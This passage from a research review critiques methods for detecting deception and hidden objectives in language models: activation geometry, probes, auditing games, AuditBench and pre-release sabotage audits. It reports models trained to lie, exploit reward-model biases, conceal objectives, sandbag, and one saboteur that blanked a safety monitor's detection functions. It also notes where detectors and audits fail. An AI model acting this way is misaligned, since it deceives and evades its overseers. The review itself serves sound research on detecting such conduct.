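Syed's intervention is more convincing than the 99.6% separation alone because it shows that the direction $v$ influences the behaviour in at least three of the models. Subtracting $v$ from the activations of the fine-tuned Qwen model reduced the number of answers with unrequested code from 70 to 32 out of 115, while subtracting random directions of the same length had little effect. The same comparison gave similar results for Llama and Ministral but mixed results for Gemma.

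An auditor would need many harmless fine-tunes to turn the secure-code control into a null distribution, and each would have to change the model measurably. Some should teach secure code, and others unrelated skills or a new style of answer. If the insecure-code model stood out from all of them on the same prompts, the auditor would have evidence of an unusual change. The auditor would still need to read the model's answers to find out whether the change was dangerous.

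## Geometric signs of deceptive answers

"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" warns that a planted backdoor may leave an unusually clear trace in a model's activations. Other researchers have looked for deception in models without a backdoor, by telling them to lie or giving them a reason to. But deceptive answers differ from honest ones in several ways at once. The prompt may ask for a lie, the answer may be longer or shorter, the model may be less sure of it, and the statement is usually false. A measure that responds to any of these differences can separate the two groups without detecting deception.

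### Being told to lie and lying

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked language models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as "True" or "False". The honest prompt described the model as honest, the neutral prompt gave no such description, and the deceptive prompt described it as dishonest and instructed it to assess the statement incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B was 97% accurate with the honest and neutral prompts and 10% accurate with the deceptive one.

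Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, then averaged each feature over all the statements. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout the network. The similarity between the deceptive and honest averages fell sharply between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction, and the researchers suggest that these form a compact "honesty subspace".

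However, the deceptive prompt contains different words and sets a different task. All the recorded activations come after those words, so the average would probably shift even in a model that ignored the instruction. A useful control would tell the model to write "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones, as a code the reader knows. The outputs would be the same, but nobody would be deceived. If the same features changed by the same amount, the change would indicate reversed answers rather than deception.

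Failed lies, in which a model told to lie gives a true answer, offer another control. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares them with honest answers and successful lies. Along the direction that separates honest answers from lies, failed lies looked like successful ones, so this direction tracks the instruction to lie rather than the truth of the answer. Failed lies looked like honest answers along another direction, which separates successful from failed lies. A classifier using the activations' positions along three such directions identified the type of answer with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

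The activations thus contain information about both the instruction and the outcome. A dataset without failed lies can't show which one a measure detects. In an audit, a detector of instructions would flag a model that refused to lie and miss one that lied without being told to. Even the direction that separates successful from failed lies may not be specific to deception. For a given statement, a failed lie and an honest answer are the same word, so the direction may only indicate which word the model is about to produce.

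### Residual rank and the roleplay template

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, starts from the idea that a model that lies while knowing the truth is in conflict with its own knowledge, and that this conflict makes its activations harder to compress. The proposed measure is residual rank. If a matrix holds one layer's activations with one row per token, and $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values (the strengths of its main patterns), then

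$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The final score is an average over layers. It is zero when eight patterns are enough to reproduce the matrix, which is always the case for texts of eight tokens or fewer. If all the singular values were equal, the score would be $1 - 8/n$ for $n$ tokens, or 0.2 for ten tokens and 0.8 for forty. Real singular values fall off quickly, but the score still tends to rise with text length.

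Nyoma asked three chat models simple factual questions, first plainly and then in a roleplay where the correct answer was supposed to be wrong. The comparison includes only questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the roleplay. For two of the models, the table also gives the average score for hallucinations, which are wrong answers the model gave because it didn't know the correct one.

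| Model | Honest answers | Lies | Hallucinations | Pairs where the lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | – | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

Nyoma describes this as identifying the lie without labels, but the method needs an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, and an auditor usually has a single answer of unknown type. Without such pairs, uncertainty can be mistaken for deception. In a separate unpaired comparison on the smallest model, hallucinations scored 0.208 and honest answers 0.176, so a high score there could just mean that the question was hard.

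The roleplay prompts were also longer than the plain questions. Nyoma controlled for this on 20 geography questions with the 1.5B model, padding the plain questions with repetitions of "Note:" until they had as many tokens as the roleplay prompts. Padding raised the score for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. The lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs, but the ratio of the lie score to the honest score fell from 1.49 to 1.33.

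This shows that token count isn't the whole explanation. But repeating one word probably produces similar activations, which are easy to compress, whereas a story contains many different words. A story of the same length in which the character tells the truth would be a better control. Padding can also have side effects. When Nyoma used it to check a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0, and Nyoma did not establish why.

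Nyoma gives a related warning about a probe that transferred perfectly from lies about geography to lies about science and history. All the lies used the same roleplay template and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The warning applies equally to residual rank. A steering experiment also suggests that the probe learned the template. In eight attempts, adding the probe's direction to honest runs produced storybook language, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, but never a plausible lie. Nyoma concludes that deception can be read from the activations but not written into them. A simpler explanation is that the direction represents fiction, although a direction from a different kind of lie also failed to produce plausible lies.

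Rift's best evidence comes from that other kind of lie, told in a bluffing game. The prompt told the model to make the user believe something false to win, but didn't specify the false claim. Nyoma compared these answers with answers to a prompt of similar length, in which the model had to help a teammate. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 24 facts tested on Qwen 7B and all 11 tested on Phi-3. Telling the model to make its lie sound natural didn't reduce the separation.

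The model's task still differs between the two games. Nyoma started with 35 facts and kept only those that the model knew and lied about. If the model told the truth about any of the discarded facts despite the instruction to bluff, those answers would be the kind of failed lies that *Representations in Motion* uses. If their residual rank were as high as that of the lies, the measure would be tracking the instruction.

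Using two sizes of GPT-2, Nyoma also tried to rule out falsehood as the explanation by comparing a backdoored model that lied only after a trigger word with a "naive liar" trained to give the same wrong answers every time. In the smaller size, residual rank was 0.165 for the backdoored model and 0.077 for the naive liar, but only the backdoored model's prompt contained the trigger. A twelve-token question leaves four singular values after the first eight, and adding a three-token trigger would raise that to seven. Giving the naive liar the same trigger would show how much of the difference comes from the extra tokens.

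### The path through the layers

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, looks at how a token's activation moves as it passes through the network. Each layer adds something to the activation in two steps, first from attention and then from a small feed-forward network. Recording the activation after every step gives a path $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, and Manson measures the length of each step and how sharply the path bends:

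$$S_i = \lVert x_i - x_{i-1} \rVert_G \qquad\qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert a_i \rVert_G^2\,\lVert v_i \rVert_G^2 - \langle a_i, v_i\rangle_G^2}}{\lVert v_i \rVert_G^3}$$

Here $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the path's velocity and acceleration, estimated from three neighbouring points. The subscript $G$ means that distances are measured after multiplying by the model's output matrix, so a step counts as long if it would greatly change the model's scores for the next token. The curvature $\kappa_i$ is zero on a straight path and $1/r$ on a circle of radius $r$. The final measure, which Manson calls semantic surface area, adds the two together:

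$$A' = \sum_i (S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i), \qquad \gamma = 1$$

The relative weight of the two terms depends on the scale of the activations. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has a length of 2 and a curvature of 2.83 at the corner. If the same path is ten times larger, its length is 20 and its curvature is 0.28. Typical surface areas in Manson's two models differ by a factor of 6.7, so setting $\gamma$ to 1 probably doesn't give curvature the same weight in both.

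In each conversation, a user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. Manson wrote five versions of the assistant's private thoughts (honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive and malicious) and collected 100 responses to each version from both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Three other language models rated each response's transparency as high, medium or low, and its type as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Manson then tested whether surface area differed between these categories, separately for each version of the prompt. This is a strength of the design because all the responses in a comparison follow the same instruction.

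With labels chosen by majority vote, all ten tests on Llama gave $p < 0.001$. The results for Gemma were weaker, and for the honest prompt the difference in transparency had a $p$-value of 0.555. That value fell to 0.048 when Manson kept only the responses on which all three raters agreed. Manson presents this drop as a key finding, arguing that noisy labels had hidden a real pattern.

The evidence for that is weak. Of the 63 responses that remained, the raters scored 60 as low transparency and three as medium, so the result depends on three responses. It is also one of 20 planned tests, and Manson did not correct for their number. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one $p$-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The usual correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0025. This result's $p$-value of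 0.048 is well above that threshold, although all ten of Llama's original results meet it.

Keeping only unanimous labels didn't generally strengthen the results, either. The $p$-value rose in seven of the eleven tests that Manson could run with both sets of labels, as expected with fewer responses. Manson couldn't repeat three other Gemma tests, which had been significant at the 0.05 level with majority labels, because too few of the remaining responses fell outside the largest category.

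The filter may also have introduced selection bias. The raters agreed only weakly (0.31 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the filter removed many responses, and Manson acknowledges that it may have left only the clearest cases. Choosing the filter in advance and applying it to new responses would be a fair test.

Llama's results are statistically much stronger, but they fit the theory poorly. Manson expected deception to require a more complex path, yet the least transparent answers had the smallest surface areas. The table gives average areas for Llama's unanimously labelled responses to four of the prompts, with the number of responses in brackets.

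| Prompt | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

Response length could explain this pattern, because explaining a conflict of interest takes more words than changing the subject. Manson states that the measure was normalised by response length, but the published formulas don't include this step. The total lengths and total curvatures also each correlated with surface area at more than 0.99, which is suspicious because longer steps should tend to go with lower curvature. The two totals should rise together mainly if something multiplied both, such as the number of tokens. Comparing only the first 20 tokens of each response would remove most of this problem.

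Calculating surface area doesn't require labels, but Manson needed the three raters to interpret it. An auditor would need rated responses too, because the two models' scales are so different that a threshold for one would be useless for the other. Manson also argues that the measure could detect deception that linear probes miss, but the study didn't test this by training a probe on the same responses.

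### Are deceptive answers less stable?

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option, immediately or after reasoning in writing. When the models answered immediately, the honest option was the more likely choice in about 80% of cases, and reasoning first made it even more likely. A model that recommends deception isn't itself deceiving anyone, but the researchers chose this task because it is easier to measure.

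In three separate tests, they then reworded the dilemmas, sampled five reasoning traces for each one, and added random noise to one layer's activations at every step of the reasoning. Each time, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the activation space, so activations that shift during reasoning tend to end up in an honest region.

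But the flip rates could differ without any such geometry. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest 80% of the time. Both answers come from the same process, so on average as many change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If 80 change in each direction, that is 10% of the 800 honest answers but 40% of the 200 deceptive ones. The rates differ fourfold only because honest answers are four times as common.

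This argument applies exactly to repeated sampling and approximately to rewording. Noise is different because only one of the two runs contains it. If noise raised the overall share of honest answers, the asymmetry would be real. When the models answered immediately, however, noise usually had no significant effect. Another control would use dilemmas unrelated to honesty in which the model chooses one option 80% of the time. The rarer choice should flip more often there too, so only a larger gap for deception would need a special explanation.

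The increase in honesty after reasoning can't be explained this way, since it changes the overall share of honest answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of it to geometry because the content of the reasoning seemed to predict decisions poorly. They gave another model a balanced set of traces, cut off before the decision. It correctly identified about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. They describe the 53% as no better than chance, but because the model mistook only 3% of the honest traces for deceptive ones, its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The traces therefore contain a good deal of information about the decision.

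Yuan and colleagues also tested the geometry more directly. They took the last-layer activations at the end of two reasoning traces that led to the same answer, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the probability of that answer stayed above 50%. The table shows the share of pairs for which it did and the average cosine similarity between the two activations.

| Model | Honest pairs above 50% | Deceptive pairs above 50% | Similarity, honest | Similarity, deceptive |
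|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two of the four models show a clear difference. With strong noise added, the two 4B models also show a smaller one, such as 89.6% against 85.4% for Qwen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive regions contain holes or consist of separate islands. The lower similarity is consistent with islands, but on its own it means only that deceptive answers are more spread out.

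Holes are impossible, though, if the model computes its output scores directly from these activations. Let $m_t$ be the chosen token's score minus the score of another token $t$. The probability of the chosen token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_t e^{-m_t}}$$

which is above 50% when the sum is below 1. The scores are linear in the activation, so the sum is a convex function of it. A convex function that is below 1 at both ends of a straight line is below 1 everywhere between them. The researchers followed an arc instead of a straight line, but the result is the same if the two activations have equal length.

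A pair could then fail only if one of its ends was already below 50%, perhaps because the model was less certain or was about to write a different word first. This would fit the results for Olmo, where the average probability was 0.66 along deceptive paths and 0.98 along honest ones. But holes would be possible if "last layer" refers to activations that still have to pass through that layer. Matching honest and deceptive pairs by the probabilities at their ends would show whether the difference comes from geometry or confidence.

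### Intrinsic dimension and false answers

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of directions in which they vary locally, however many coordinates each point has. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it takes up three-dimensional space. A common estimate, due to Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses the distances $T_1 < \dots < T_k$ from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

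$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\ln(T_k/T_1) + \ln(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows in proportion to that radius, as on a line, and the estimated dimension is 1.3. If they are at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, the number grows with the square of the radius, as on a sheet, and the estimated dimension is 2.5. Averaging over many points and using larger neighbourhoods makes the estimate more reliable.

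*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The inputs were questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with correct and incorrect answers. The dimension was 20 to 55 in the early layers and 8 to 12 in the layer where correctness was easiest to decode.

Fan Yin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the dimension around an individual answer could predict whether it was true. When Cho and colleagues tested this on nine of the models, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. A simple method that used labels scored between 0.78 and 0.94. It projected the activations onto eight directions that varied with correctness, averaged the correct and incorrect answers separately, and assigned each new answer to the nearer average.

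The gap exists because the activations for correct and incorrect answers form clouds of similar shape in different positions, and moving a cloud doesn't change its dimension. In a test on Qwen2 7B, a classifier that allowed the two clouds to have different shapes improved the AUROC by only 0.010 over logistic regression, and splitting each cloud into two or three clusters made detection worse. If deception also moves activations without reshaping them, no measure of a cloud's shape alone will detect it, and labels are useful for finding the direction of the shift.

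However, the labels in this study mark false answers, which aren't necessarily lies. The researchers also wrote the answers into the text, so the models weren't asserting anything. When Qwen2 7B generated its own answers to multiple-choice questions from another dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. Cho and colleagues therefore present their results as a description of where models encode correctness and leave detection in free-form answers to future work.

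Length doesn't explain the result, because a probe using only length scored 0.54. The control for wording is weaker. It added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answers, and a probe still scored 0.926 on new questions. But the activations came from the last token, and the openings left the end of each answer unchanged. If the correct answers in TruthfulQA have a characteristic style, this control would miss it.

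Testing on other datasets raises the same doubt. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, and between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together helped considerably in the larger chat models, as it did for the deception probes discussed earlier.

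To test whether a measure detects deception rather than falsehood, researchers need answers that are false or deceptive, but not both. Suppose that a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it sincerely answers "Sydney", the answer is false but honest, whereas if it answers "Canberra" to mislead the user, the answer is true but deceptive. A measure of deception should flag "Canberra" and not "Sydney", and a measure of falsehood would do the reverse. To build such a test, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, which is the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described.

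## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

To test whether auditors can find a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective somebody already knows. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective into a model, and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

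### Planting and finding the objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks and colleagues planted the objective:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.
2. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases.
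3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing.

The second stage left out five of the biases, but the replica that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B came to exploit those five more often too. Nobody had rewarded it for exploiting them, so this is the best evidence that it had an objective and not just a set of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game identified the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not all teams succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. None of the methods credited with success was CKA, RSA or manifold capacity.

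Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, so Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and that pooling many parallel agents' findings raised this to 42%. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

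Prompting revealed less about the open replica than about the original model. Asking the original model for the user's next message instead of the assistant's revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking for text about the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on the invented documents and when the replica quoted a country's population without being asked, added needless decimal places or recommended films. But they knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. They ran no auditing game on the replica and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

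### AuditBench

Studying one planted objective gives little evidence about others, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All of them were then trained not to confess to it.

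An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6 |
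| Many generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The five that use activations helped on average only when the model had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, where success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, which also penalised confessions directly, they did slightly worse than chat alone. None of the 13 configurations included CKA, RSA or capacity, so there is no direct evidence of how well these measures would have worked.

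One case suggests that probe-free measures would also have difficulty finding a behaviour that generic prompts don't trigger. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No activation-based tool helped the agent find this. Three of those tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably contained little trace of a behaviour that depends on the user's employer. Having the model generate the user's side of the conversation worked in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model produced users who mentioned Anthropic.

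*AuditBench* also can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it is looking for one. Some of the models may not have learned their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen versions before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a small number of parameters, worked on all seven. If another tool found nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

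The training method can distort results in both directions. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so testing a tool on damaged models can make it look worse than it is. But training on invented documents sometimes left traces of the planted topic in activations on unrelated text, which makes detection too easy. A goal that emerged in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

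### Audits before release

Anthropic audits its new Claude models before releasing them, and in January 2026 it published a blind test of a lighter version of that audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

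The researcher classified all five correctly. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had responded by making its detection functions return nothing. On its own, the automated part of the audit caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but their scores had little effect on averages over thousands of others. CKA has a similar weakness, because a few revealing inputs may hardly affect a score computed over all inputs.

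This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that doesn't hide its sabotage, but Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to conceal anything or to recognise tests. The evidence about false alarms is weaker. The audit made no errors on two harmless models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

The audit relied on behaviour and human judgement, not on geometry. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a way to compare models, called logit diff amplification, but it also works on outputs. Kocher and colleagues explain that the technique exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token, so that rare behaviours become more common.

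Concealed behaviour is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. According to Kocher and colleagues, they classified only one of the five models correctly. Training a suspect model to do better can expose hidden ability, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. The auditors also had no access to the original models, so they could not make most comparisons of activations before and after training.

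### One set of activations, two goals

A goal concerns what a model would do across many situations, including some an auditor hasn't tried, while a measure of geometry describes the activations on the inputs the auditor chose. Two hypothetical models might both add chocolate to recipes, one simply because it learned to and the other to get a higher score from a reward model.

| Prompt | Model with a habit | Model with an objective |
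|---|---|---|
| Give me a pancake recipe | Adds chocolate | Adds chocolate |
| The same, with a note that reward models now dislike chocolate | Adds chocolate | Leaves it out |

If the auditor uses only prompts of the first kind, the two models could have identical activations. CKA, RSA and capacity are computed only from the activations and any labels, so they would then give identical results for both models, even with more precise measurement. A probe or behavioural test limited to those prompts couldn't distinguish the models either.

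Using more inputs helps only if some of them reveal the difference. Suppose a model's hidden objective affects one in every 1,000 ordinary prompts. A random sample of 50 prompts would include at least one of these 5% of the time, and a sample of 2,100 would 88% of the time. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing prompts they suspect will trigger the objective, but this requires some idea of what the objective might be.

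Even on the right inputs, the geometry of a layer's activations doesn't show how the rest of the network uses them. If a network answers "yes" whenever $w \cdot h$ is positive, where $h$ is its last hidden layer, replacing $w$ with $-w$ reverses every answer but leaves $h$ unchanged, so CKA between the original and modified networks at that layer is exactly 1.

CKA can be near zero for networks that compute the same function, just as it can be 1 at a given layer for networks whose outputs always differ. In the earlier example, where an update added one neuron to fifty directions of variance 1, suppose the new neuron has a variance of 1,000 and no connection to the next layer. The network computes the same function as before, but CKA between the two versions of the layer is only 0.007.

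### How often geometry and behaviour come apart

Constructed cases show what is possible, but they don't show what happens in trained language models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite a 2025 proof by Braun and colleagues that similarity in representation and in function can be entirely decoupled. To look for cases of this in trained models, they gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and called the two parts "pre-decision" and "post-decision".

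| Comparison between models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Pre-decision layers | 0.875 |
| Post-decision layers | 0.274 |
| Problems on which the two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which they gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Models with random weights | 0.864 |

They conclude that the models agree on how to represent a problem but reason about it differently. The drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 can't establish this alone, because models can have a low CKA and still perform the same computation. The activations came from the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything, so "reasoning" here means processing in later layers. Those layers prepare the next token, and the models tokenize text differently, which could lower CKA even when the models reach the same answer in the same way.

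The comparison by answer is more useful. Models that disagreed about an answer had, if anything, more similar activations (0.951) than models that agreed (0.906). This difference may not be real, because Usama and Chang used the ordinary CKA formula, which gives higher scores when there are fewer inputs, and the number of problems in each group varied. The formula may also explain why untrained models scored higher than trained ones, since Tang and colleagues found the reverse with debiased scores. For the five problems that every model solved, the CKA of 0.912 is almost meaningless, because unrelated random activations of this width would score above 0.99. The study still shows that a high score on this common formula gives no assurance that two models will answer alike.

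Usama and Chang's third result concerns whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Deleting the probe's directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, which isn't surprising given how little the probe had captured.

Another way to separate geometry from behaviour is to change the geometry deliberately. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used CKA to make the members of an ensemble differ, hoping that they would learn different features. In image classification, linear probes on these ensembles did substantially better on unfamiliar data than probes on ensembles whose members differed only at random. In language modelling, none of the many variants did better than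 the randomly differing ensembles, possibly because the models rearranged their activations without usefully changing their predictions. Accuracy on new text can't confirm this explanation, because equally accurate models can make different predictions.

There is also evidence that geometry carries information about behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games and write together in 276 pairs, including each model with itself. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better but produced less original writing. In a game where one player guesses the other's secret word from a one-word hint, the predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar.

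The effect remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for model size and differences in ability. It was strongest in the early layers, which suggests that it comes from similar representations of word meaning. These would help two models predict each other's words even without a shared goal. Model family is also an unreliable guide to similarity. Models from the same family usually had similar activations, but the lowest score of all, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3.

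*Contravariance Theory* offers a more principled reason to expect similar geometry from similar behaviour. It considers two networks whose activations are related by a linear map in two neighbouring layers. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in the earlier layer, and $m$ the smallest number whose nonlinear effect the task requires. Under the theorem's conditions, the fraction of neurons that match one-to-one, up to rescaling, is at least

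$$\frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires 800 of them, at least 80% must match. A second theorem applies to sufficiently minimal networks and hard tasks, which have fewer solutions than easy ones. Under these conditions, a linear relation at the last layer extends back through all earlier layers.

This limits the constructed cases above, because a minimal network would have no disconnected neuron of variance 1,000. It doesn't help much with hidden goals, because large language models have a great deal of spare capacity, as pruning shows, and the theorems cover only the inputs that belong to the task. Two models could solve the same hard task, match neuron for neuron on all of its inputs, and pursue different goals on other inputs.

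### Narrowing the search with a reference model

A defender of geometric measures could reply that an auditor with a trusted earlier version of the model only needs to find where the two versions differ and investigate there, rather than infer the goal from a single score. For instance, the auditor could use the worst-case decoding distance described earlier to choose which transcripts to read first.

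*Diff Mining* shows how much a comparison of this kind can achieve, although it compares outputs instead of activations. For each token $v$ that could follow a text $x$, it computes the difference between the scores that the fine-tuned and base models give that token:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The method does this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts, records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and lists the tokens recorded most often. For the replica of the 2025 model, the list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens on the list to at least a third of the 52 biases, even though the model had learned to hide the biases and the texts were unrelated to them.

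The choice of texts still mattered. Colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, because the corresponding bias concerns answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues also knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that knowledge who saw "JavaScript" would have a topic to investigate, but wouldn't know that the model believed reward models penalise semicolons. "AI" repeatedly appeared near the top, which was a better clue to the objective itself.

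CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distances would all miss some of the most useful evidence in such a comparison, the average change in activations, because they ignore any shift common to all inputs. A method by Julian Minder and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues use to check planted models, averages the change over 10,000 web passages and translates the result into words. For narrowly trained models, this can reveal the subject of the training. The average is less informative when the fine-tuning data also include unrelated text, as ordinary training data would.

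Suppose that a comparison does lead an auditor to recipes. Several follow-up tests would then have to succeed before the auditor could claim a hidden objective:

- **The behaviour extends to new cases.** If the model is pleasing reward models, it should also act on biases for which it never received a reward, as the replica did with the five held-out ones.
- **It changes when the reason for it changes.** A model with the objective should drop the chocolate on learning that reward models dislike it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a related test, in which they described new biases in the prompt and checked whether the replica exploited them.
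- **Interventions have the predicted effect.** Removing the suspicious direction should reduce the whole range of behaviours, from recipes to chemistry, while removing random directions should not.
- **The model conceals what it knows.** Before its concealment training, the replica explained that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, it described the same habits as helpful. An auditor who has both versions can compare their answers.

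Only the third test requires activations, and its result is still a change in behaviour. Each test also needs a comparison with harmless updates, which can introduce new habits too.

The reference model may also be hard to obtain. In these games, the two versions differed mainly in the planted behaviour. In a commercial model, the same training that might produce a hidden objective also teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and refuse dangerous requests, so the objective would be one of thousands of differences. An auditor can't assume it would be prominent, since activation-based detectors can fail when a model is trained against them.
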